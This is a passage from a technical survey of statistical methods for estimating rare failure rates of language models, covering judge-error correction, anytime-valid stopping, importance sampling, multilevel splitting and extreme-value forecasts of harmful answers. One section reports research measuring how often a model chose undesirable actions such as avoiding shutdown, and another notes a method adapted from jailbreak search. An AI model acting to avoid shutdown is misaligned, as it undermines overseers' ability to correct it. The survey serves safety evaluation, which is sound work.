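| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

The probability that a system with a clean result is unsafe differs from these percentages because it also depends on how common unsafe systems are. Suppose one system in ten has a failure rate of 0.1% and the other nine never fail. After 520 clean outputs, the probability that a system is unsafe falls only from 10% to 6.2%.

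Kaur measures the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. In the main example, the failure rate is either $p$ or half of that. Multiplying the odds of the riskier hypothesis by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. For a clean result and for exactly one failure, the ratios are

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-np/2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1} \approx 2e^{-np/2}.$$

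The factor of 2 appears because a failure is twice as likely under the riskier hypothesis. With 520 prompts, the results are:

| Riskier rate | Safer rate | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |

At the lowest rates, a test with no failures hardly changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them. The two results are equally strong evidence when $e^{np/2} = 2e^{-np/2}$, which gives $p = \ln 2/n$, or 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than one failure.

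A clean result is stronger evidence for the safer hypothesis than one failure is for the riskier hypothesis only when the riskier rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%. Above about 0.27%, one failure also favours the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one predicts more than one failure. At a rate of 1%, for example, it predicts 5.2 failures in 520 prompts. These limits assume that the safer rate is half the riskier one. If it were a tenth, the two results would be equally strong at a riskier rate of about 0.25%.

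If the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible example is enough to show that it can. A test in which the output never appears is almost no evidence that it can't.

Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare ones. If the riskier hypothesis is a failure rate of 1%, it takes 458 outputs without a failure to cut its odds to a tenth. At 0.01%, it takes about 46,000. A test limited to 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds, even with no failures, if the riskier rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur acknowledges that the failure rates in these calculations are assumed, because developers have published few measured ones.

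A more skilful test can give much stronger evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail if the model is safe (a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9). A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean outputs to provide the same evidence when the riskier of the two failure rates being compared is 0.1%. But the whole attack counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt in response to earlier answers. The team also has to know both success rates. Measuring the 90% rate requires a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur says that laboratories almost never report this measurement.

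### Clustered outputs and unfamiliar prompts

The rule of three assumes independent outputs. Suppose a tester generates ten outputs for each of 30 prompts and none of the 300 fails. If the outputs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If some prompts always fail and the others never do, repeating a prompt adds no information, so the test has only 30 useful trials and the bound for new prompts is 9.5%. The right bound is usually between these two, but the tester can't work it out from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary enough to estimate how strongly outputs to the same prompt resemble each other. That estimate has to come from another test.

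Published results sometimes don't make clear whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts but also says that the testers sampled five responses per prompt. The failure rate is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. If each of the four prompts had at least one harmful response, the rate is between 0.24% and 1.2% of responses. The rate per response matters more to users, since they receive responses, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

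A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a test shows that the failure rate is below 0.1% on one kind of prompt, and that kind makes up 99% of real requests. The other 1% could fail every time, so the overall bound is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. A larger test on the same kind of prompt could not lower the bound below 1%.

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was about 0.18 within the test sets and 0.06 between them and the real queries. The tests therefore don't represent ordinary use, which is expected because they were designed to imitate attacks. It matters more whether they resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

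### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss failures and flag harmless outputs. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of failures that it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge flags a share

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

of all outputs. Solving for $p$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical screening in 1978:

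$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to language-model judges. It estimates $s$ and $f$ from outputs that people have also labelled, and adds a confidence interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula to convert a limit on the failure rate into a flag rate, in order to test whether the failure rate is below that limit.

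Suppose that $p = 0.0001$, $f = 0.001$ and $s = 0.9$. Among a million outputs there are 100 failures, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the harmless outputs. Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or 8%, are real failures. The flag rate is 0.00109, nearly 11 times the true failure rate, and the formula corrects it:

$$\frac{0.0010899 - 0.001}{0.9 - 0.001} = 0.0001.$$

But this correction only works if the tester knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the tester estimated it at 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the corrected failure rate would be 0.00021, twice the true value. With an estimate of 0.0011, it would be negative. To estimate the false-positive rate to within about 10%, people would have to check around 100,000 harmless outputs. Even if the tester knew both error rates exactly, random variation in the number of flags would give the corrected failure rate a relative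 standard error of 37%, compared with 10% for a perfect judge.

Having people check the flagged outputs is usually more efficient. In this example, they would check 1,090 outputs and confirm 90 failures. Dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 failures, with a relative standard error of about 11% if the sensitivity is known. Checking the flagged outputs removes false alarms but doesn't reveal failures the judge missed.

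Missed failures matter most when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied model judges for AI agents that handle customers' transactions and measured a sensitivity of roughly 0.2, counted by type of defect. On one data set, the judge flagged nothing. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.2 and raises no false alarms, 300 unflagged outputs give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5%, compared with 1% for a judge that misses nothing. The paper concludes that a flag rate close to zero from such a judge is weak evidence about the true failure rate.

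Testers can also estimate the false-positive rate from a test that produced no false positives. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a screening programme for a disorder that affects one newborn in 250,000. The programme had tested about 13,000 babies before the first positive result. If the test never gave false alarms, that baby would certainly have the disorder. If the false-positive rate were 1 in 13,000, the probability would be only 4.9%. The rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 would reduce it to about 2%. The paper points out that this seemingly cautious bound makes the disorder look less likely. A tester who uses a high estimate of a judge's false-positive rate makes the same mistake, because correcting for more false positives lowers the estimated failure rate.

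The error rates also have to apply to the outputs in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models' outputs, and that the correction becomes unstable when $s - f$ is small. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that rates measured on a convenient set of examples can mislead if the judge finds riskier or more widely seen content harder to label.

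### Stopping when the result looks good

Generating and labelling outputs takes resources, so testers like to stop as soon as the answer seems clear. Doing so makes ordinary 95% confidence intervals unreliable, because their coverage is guaranteed only when the number of outputs is fixed in advance.

Suppose a system fails exactly 1% of the time, and a tester wants to show that its failure rate is below 1%. The tester checks the upper bound after every output and stops when it falls below 1%. With no failures, this happens after 299 outputs. If one output has failed by then, the tester continues and stops at 473 outputs unless a second one fails, and so on.

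| Failures so far | Outputs at which the bound falls below 1% | Chance of stopping at this point | Total chance of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 473 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 628 | 1.8% | 9.3% |

Each bound is valid on its own, but a tester who computes several has several chances to be wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary test without limit is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

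### Testing by betting

An e-process measures the evidence against a hypothesis and stays valid however often the tester looks at it. It starts at 1, never becomes negative and depends only on the results so far. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The tester can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the e-process reaches 20.

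One way to build an e-process is to bet against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 1%, and the tester bets that it is 0.1%. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each output by the probability of the result under the bet, divided by its probability at a rate of 1%:

- A clean output multiplies the capital by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091.
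- A failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the tester can't expect to gain. At a higher rate, the average factor is below 1. The capital after any number of outputs is the product of the factors. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that multiplying them preserves the guarantee.

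The capital first passes 20 after 332 clean outputs. A test with a fixed size needs 299, so a test that can stop at any time needs 33 more. Each failure divides the capital by ten, and recovering from it takes about 254 more clean outputs.

The choice of bet affects how quickly the tester can reach a conclusion:

| Bet | Clean outputs needed if nothing fails | Extra clean outputs per failure |
|---|---|---|
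| Failure rate is 0 | 299 | No recovery, because the capital falls to 0 |
| Failure rate is 0.1% | 332 | About 254 |
| Failure rate is 0.5% | 595 | About 138 |

The test remains valid whatever the bet, but a bad bet can make it useless. With the bet on 0.1%, the capital grows in the long run only if the true rate is below about 0.39%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the system satisfies the 1% limit, but the tester would probably still lose almost all the capital. Splitting the starting capital between several bets reduces this risk, but the capital then grows more slowly when one of them is right.

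Clustered outputs are also a problem for an e-process. The guarantee requires that, if the hypothesis is true, each new output has at least a 1% chance of failing, even given the earlier results. After ten outputs to one prompt without a failure, the eleventh probably won't fail either, so a tester who wants a conclusion about many prompts should draw a new prompt for each bet.

### Anytime-valid evaluation in 2026

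Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use e-processes for audits in which people choose each new test case after seeing the previous results. The method tests two claims. The first is that the system performs above a chosen threshold on every sufficiently large group of inputs. Rejecting it means the auditor has found a weakness. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a weakness within a stated budget. Rejecting that claim means the system has passed this audit. The results can't measure average performance, because the auditor looks for difficult cases on purpose.

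The paper reports that such audits can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. For example, an auditor might test the claim that accuracy is at least 90% in every group by betting that it is only 70% in a suspicious group. Each wrong answer triples the auditor's capital and each right answer multiplies it by 0.78, so 6 wrong answers in 20 bring it to 21.6 times its starting value. A small sample is enough here because the failures are common, but it would not be enough to show that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 outputs.

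Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows without limit, a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists. In a real audit with a limited budget, nobody can be sure that the strategy would do so.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to put an interval around a model's average score on a benchmark. The interval contains every possible score that the data have not rejected. To save labels, the method selects the questions expected to be most informative and uses predictions for the rest, then corrects for both. It reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than the methods it was compared with. This reduces only the labeling, because the model must still answer every question.

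The method in *CELEUS* is designed for average scores and would be a poor choice for rare failures. To extend its conclusion from the benchmark to new questions, it widens the interval by an amount that depends on the size of the benchmark. With 10,000 questions and 1 percentage point of the allowed 5% error reserved for this step, the interval grows by 1.6 percentage points on each side. That makes little difference when measuring an accuracy of 80%, but it makes the interval far too wide to measure a failure rate of 0.01%.

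Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative. On some of their artificial data sets, choosing questions at random worked better. One reason is that a question with a very small chance of selection needs a large correction when it comes up. The tester has to place smaller bets to allow for this, so the evidence grows more slowly.

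### Bayesian stopping

Many Bayesian statisticians see no problem with stopping a test when the results look good. As *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains, a stopping rule can make some data more likely to appear, but by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. After 300 outputs without a failure, a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whether the tester had planned for 300 or stopped on impulse.

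This doesn't prevent the false claims in the earlier example. Suppose a Bayesian tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and stops when the probability of a rate below 1% reaches 95%. This tester would stop after 298, 472 or 627 outputs, in each case one output earlier than the ordinary tester. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the Bayesian, like the ordinary tester, would falsely claim a rate below 1% about 9% of the time by the third stopping point. As with Bayesian intervals for small tests, the 95% holds only on average over systems whose true rates follow the starting assumption.

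Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle early stopping: the conclusion doesn't depend on the stopping rule, the stated probabilities are right on average over the prior, and false alarms stay limited when a particular hypothesis is true. They prove that all three can hold under suitable conditions, but conclude that good performance in practice depends on the model, the prior and the purpose of the test. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) objects that most users choose a prior for convenience and don't really believe it, which undermines a guarantee that averages over that prior.

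The prior has the most influence when a test finds few or no failures. For the contrast agent with no reactions in 167 patients, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to express ignorance, gives about 1.1%. Winkler and colleagues also tried a prior based on the old agent's risk, which lowered the bound to 0.11%. They recommend using real prior knowledge and stating it openly. That is harder for a new AI model, because there may be no comparable system with a measured failure rate.

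The UK AI Security Institute has built Bayesian stopping into a tool called optstop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its main rule, which is to stop testing once the credible interval is narrow enough. This interval is the range that contains the true value with a stated probability, 97% by default. The paper's experiments used a target width of 5 percentage points. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, the rule would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

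A fixed interval width is a weak standard for rare events. With a uniform prior instead of optstop's own model, about 80 trials without a success would give an interval narrower than 5 points. Pilditch recognises this problem, so optstop multiplies the width by five when the measured success rate is below 1%. In the simplified calculation, that raises the minimum to about 420 trials, but a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 66% chance of showing no success in 420 trials. The lowest score in the nine tests was around 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch checked it separately.

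The safeguard also applies only when successes are rare, because it is meant for tests of dangerous abilities, where even a rare success matters. If a tester counts harmless answers as successes, a system that fails 0.1% of the time scores 99.9%, and the safeguard does not apply. To trigger it, the tester has to count harmful answers as successes.

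## Estimating rare failures across many prompts since 2024

Plain sampling needs a huge number of outputs to measure a rare failure. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that need far fewer. These methods use information beyond whether an output failed, such as the model's logits, the probability of a harmful answer, or a score for how close an output came to failing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a deliberately simple version of the problem. The model reads a random prompt and produces one token by greedy decoding. It fails if a token chosen in advance has the highest logit. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the failure rate is the probability of drawing a prompt that produces this token.

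They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. They drew the token at each position independently, so the probability of a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To find the true failure rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then picked up to 256 target tokens for each model and kind of prompt, all with failure rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually find no failures.

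### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let $p(x)$ be the original probability of prompt $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability under the proposal. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the prompt produces the target token and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ gives

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x p(x)\,F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x).$$

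The sum on the right is an average over prompts from the proposal, so the tester estimates it by drawing prompts from $q$, counting each failure as $p(x)/q(x)$ and each success as zero, and averaging the results. If the proposal makes a prompt 1,000 times as likely as the original distribution does, a failure on that prompt counts as 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failing prompt that the original distribution can.

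Suppose the failure rate is 0.0001, half of the prompts from the proposal fail, and all failures have the same weight. The weight must then be 0.0002, because half of it has to equal the failure rate. On average, 100 draws produce 50 failures, with a standard deviation of 5, so the relative standard error is 10%. Plain sampling would need a million draws for the same precision.

Unequal weights can make the estimate much worse. Suppose the true failure rate is about 0.0001, with half coming from short prompts and half from long ones, but the proposal draws failing short prompts 49.9% of the time and failing long prompts only 0.1% of the time. If the weights are equal within each group, they are about 0.0001 for short prompts and 0.05 for long ones. There is a 90% chance that 100 draws include no failing long prompt, which gives an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true rate. If one does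 appear, the estimate jumps to about 0.00055. The average over many tests is correct, but a single test usually underestimates the rate, and its results don't reveal this.

### Two ways to search for failing prompts

Wu and Hilton built proposals in two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, a token-by-token search, keeps the positions in the prompt independent but makes some tokens more likely. It uses the gradient of the target token's logit, which estimates how much that logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. If $s_i(x_i)$ is the average estimate for token $x_i$ at position $i$, the new probabilities are

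$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

Here $T$ controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution and is unrelated to the model's decoding temperature. For example, if a token has an original probability of 0.01 and a score 3 higher than every other token's, its new probability at $T = 1$ is 0.17. The scores and the proposal depend on each other, so the method starts from the original distribution and refines both over 256 rounds of 256 prompts.

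The token-by-token search treats the effects of tokens as additive, so it can miss a failure that depends on a combination of tokens. For example, the target token might have the highest logit only when the last two prompt tokens are identical.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling is a whole-prompt search, which scores each prompt by the target token's actual logit $M(x)$:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{M(x)/T}}{Z}.$$

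As in Karan and Du's work on whole outputs, the constant $Z$ is a sum with too many terms to compute, so the method samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which doesn't require $Z$. Each candidate replaces one token of the current prompt, at a random position, and the gradient guides the choice of the new token. The weights do require $Z$, but the sampled prompts also give an estimate of it, because the average of $e^{-M(x)/T}$ over prompts from the proposal is $1/Z$.

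Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from a program that searches for jailbreaks. They point out that any method of finding failures can become a method of estimating their rate if the tester can calculate the weights.

### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

A search that finds no failing prompt gives an estimate of zero, and in some cases no search can succeed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Nobody can find a prompt that produces a particular hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

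Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the internal list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits. The method runs the model on $n$ random prompts and splits each list into its component in a direction that favours the target token and the remainder. It then combines every prompt's component with every prompt's remainder, which gives $n^2$ artificial lists. The estimate is the share of these lists that would give the target token the highest logit. About 65,000 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting the values lets the software count the failures without checking each combination.

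Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs independently on one prompt in 1,000. The failure rate is then one in a million. Among 10,000 prompts, about 10 have an unusual value in the first part and about 10 in the second, but there is only a 1% chance that at least one prompt has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 are failures, matching the true rate of one in a million.

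The method has no advantage over plain sampling if one part alone determines the failure, and it can be badly wrong if the parts depend on each other. QLD chooses parts that are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still be extreme on the same unusual prompts. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more prompts, its results improved but levelled off while still worse than those of the searches. This suggests that dependence between the parts was the main limit.

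### Results on small models

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate $r$ and an estimate $\hat r$, it is

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70. The averages over the eight kinds of prompt were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
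|---|---|---|---|
| Best single estimate for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Whole-prompt search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The top row represents plain sampling, which can't distinguish between the tokens when it finds no failures. Both searches did better than QLD on average. The token-by-token search got worse as the models got larger, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Which search did better also depended on the kind of prompt. With the four-layer model, the whole-prompt search had a loss of 0.55 on lists of letters paired with words, against 2.30 for the token-by-token search. On Spanish text, the whole-prompt search did worse, with a loss of 2.19 against 1.66.

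The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often gave. Before calculating these losses, Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose three constants they fitted to the known true rates. A tester in practice wouldn't know those rates and couldn't make this adjustment. The table therefore shows how well the estimates distinguish between more and less likely tokens, but not how accurate they would be in practice.

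### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It requires a score that rises as a draw gets closer to failing. Let $S$ be the score of a random draw, and let $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ be thresholds, the last of which marks a failure. A draw above one threshold is also above all the lower ones, so

$$P(S \ge L_K) = P(S \ge L_1) \times P(S \ge L_2 \mid S \ge L_1) \times \dots \times P(S \ge L_K \mid S \ge L_{K-1}).$$

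If there are six factors of 0.1 each, the failure rate is one in a million, although the tester never has to estimate a probability below one in ten. The usual procedure is:

1. Draw a population of samples and calculate their scores.
2. Set the next threshold so that a fixed share of the population is above it.
3. Discard the samples below the threshold and replace them with copies of the others.
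4. Change the samples at random, rejecting any change that would take a score below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure level, then multiply the shares.

With 5,400 independent samples at each of six levels (32,400 in total), the relative standard error would be about 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million samples to match that. The real saving is smaller because copies start out identical and need many random changes before they are nearly independent.

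Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019. Images suit the method because a small change to the pixels gives a slightly different image, whereas replacing one word can change a text completely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by applying splitting to the model's internal numbers, which QLD also works with, instead of to its prompts. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so a score of zero or more counts as a failure.

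Their method first records the internal numbers for 65,536 random prompts and rescales them to be uncorrelated. It then fits a Student-t distribution to them, which makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does. Splitting starts with 2,000 samples, and about 40% survive each level, so a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels. At each level, every sample goes through 900 small random changes that favour values common under the fitted distribution.

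The result is therefore the failure rate under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the rate for real prompts. Some of the samples may not correspond to any possible prompt. Parulekar and Liu compared curves using 12 target tokens for each of three kinds of prompt. For hexadecimal strings, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a bell curve, compared with one of the 12 with their chosen curve. The choice of curve made little difference for the other two kinds of prompt.

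### Underestimates and overestimates

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new loss, which doesn't require anyone to adjust estimates of zero using the true rates. For a true rate $r$ and an estimate $\hat r$, it is

$$r^{\alpha-2}\int_r^{\hat r}\frac{t-r}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front gives the same relative error about the same loss whether the true rate is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how heavily underestimates count compared with overestimates. They count equally at $\alpha = 1.5$, and at $\alpha = 2$ the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss if $\varepsilon$ is zero. For a true rate of $10^{-7}$, the losses are as follows, with $\varepsilon$ included only in the last row because it changes the others by less than 2%:

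| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| Zero | 334 | About 303,000 |

They repeated the earlier experiment on the same models and kinds of prompt. The average losses were:

| Method | α = 1.5 (1, 2 and 4 layers) | α = 2 (1, 2 and 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
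| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Token-by-token search | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Whole-prompt search | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting did best, although it was nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD did best on all three models. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and overestimates add little to the loss at $\alpha = 2$. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes gives an estimate that is thousands of times too low, and a few of these account for most of the average. About 90% of QLD's average of 2,017 on the two-layer model also comes from one kind of prompt, the hexadecimal strings.

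The searches came last because they often gave estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton had ranked them above QLD, but had used a correction that replaced the zeros with positive values. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published code for QLD, which improved its results.

The choice between the two values of $\alpha$ should depend on the purpose of the estimate. Suppose a tester considers failure rates of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ equally likely. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is $10^{-7}$ at $\alpha = 1.5$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\alpha = 2$. Only $5 \times 10^{-6}$ gives the correct expected number of failures, 5,000 in a billion requests. A developer who wants to predict the number of failures therefore has a reason to prefer $\alpha = 2$. If the estimates are used to decide which of many possible failures to investigate, large overestimates also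 waste effort, so $\alpha = 1.5$ may be more suitable.

The comparison is less certain for the rarest tokens. At a rate of $10^{-9}$, even 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four failures, so the estimate treated as the true rate has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with few recorded failures, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$. It still did better on all three models for tokens with 50 to 200 recorded failures, or rates of about 1 to 5 in 100 million. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as the searches, so the methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

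All of these results come from tiny models, random prompts and single-token failures. A developer could simply block a single unwanted token, but developers worry about longer outputs and actions, which these experiments don't cover.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

In 2025, Jones and colleagues studied harmful answers from commercial models. A small test can miss the most dangerous prompts, so they tried to predict the highest failure probability of any prompt in a large deployment.

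Their method converts each failure probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. The score is −2.63 for $p = 10^{-6}$, −2.22 for $p = 10^{-4}$ and 0.37 for $p = 0.5$. Let $Q$ be the score that one in $n$ prompts exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, shows that the maximum follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution, one of the three. For high scores, this gives a straight line,

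$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of $n$.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts have failure probabilities above $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1% have failure probabilities above $10^{-4}$. Then $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.52$, and the line predicts a failure probability of 0.002 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the top prompt in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ moves the exponent of the failure probability a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and −1.78.

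The last line of the paper's derivation has $\ln n - b$ instead of $\ln n + b$. In this example, the wrong sign would give 0.994 instead of 0.002 for the top prompt in 10,000. The sign error is probably only a misprint, because the forecasts in the main experiment had average errors below 0.02 in absolute terms.

For that experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information on each of 19 topics. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, mostly measuring the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For comparison, they tried a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the requests follow a bell curve.

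The forecasts covered three quantities, with these average errors in orders of magnitude:

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one output per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line's estimate was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An underestimate can make a model look safer than it is.

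The line needs a reasonably large test. When used to predict the highest probability among 10,000 requests from a test of 100, it had an average error of 2.15 orders of magnitude, slightly worse than the log-normal fit's 2.10. With a test of 1,000 requests, the line's average error was 1.29 and the log-normal fit's was 2.03.

The third quantity can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, so a developer who looks only for prompts that fail often would miss this risk.

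The probability of one particular sentence is only a lower bound on the failure probability. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. Forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but many of these probabilities were large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

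Estimating failure probabilities from samples also introduces a bias, because the highest observed rates are partly due to chance. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a failure probability of 0.01 and a tester samples each one 100 times. There is a 97% chance that at least one will have an observed rate of 0.05 or more. A line through the ten highest scores would then be fitted to differences caused only by chance.

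Jones and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary use. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which developers use to adapt a model to a task, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose an undesirable action, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The method's average absolute error in estimating the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. They acknowledge that answers to such questions might not reflect what the model does in open-ended situations.

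The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of requests are untested. In the earlier example, extending the line to a billion prompts gives a highest failure probability of 45%, which approaches 100% as the number of prompts grows. If prompts' failure probabilities have an upper limit below 100%, the line will eventually overestimate the risk. The models date from 2024, and the test and the simulated deployment used requests from the same source. Attackers who change their methods after each refusal would produce a different distribution of prompts, for which the forecast might be far too low.

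### Estimating failure rates from outputs alone

Many testers have no access to a model's logits or internal numbers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced RareTrap, which needs only the model's outputs and a score for how severe each one is. It applies multilevel splitting to prompts, which requires a way to change a text gradually. RareTrap solves this by generating each prompt from a short list of random numbers:

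1. Draw the numbers from a bell curve.
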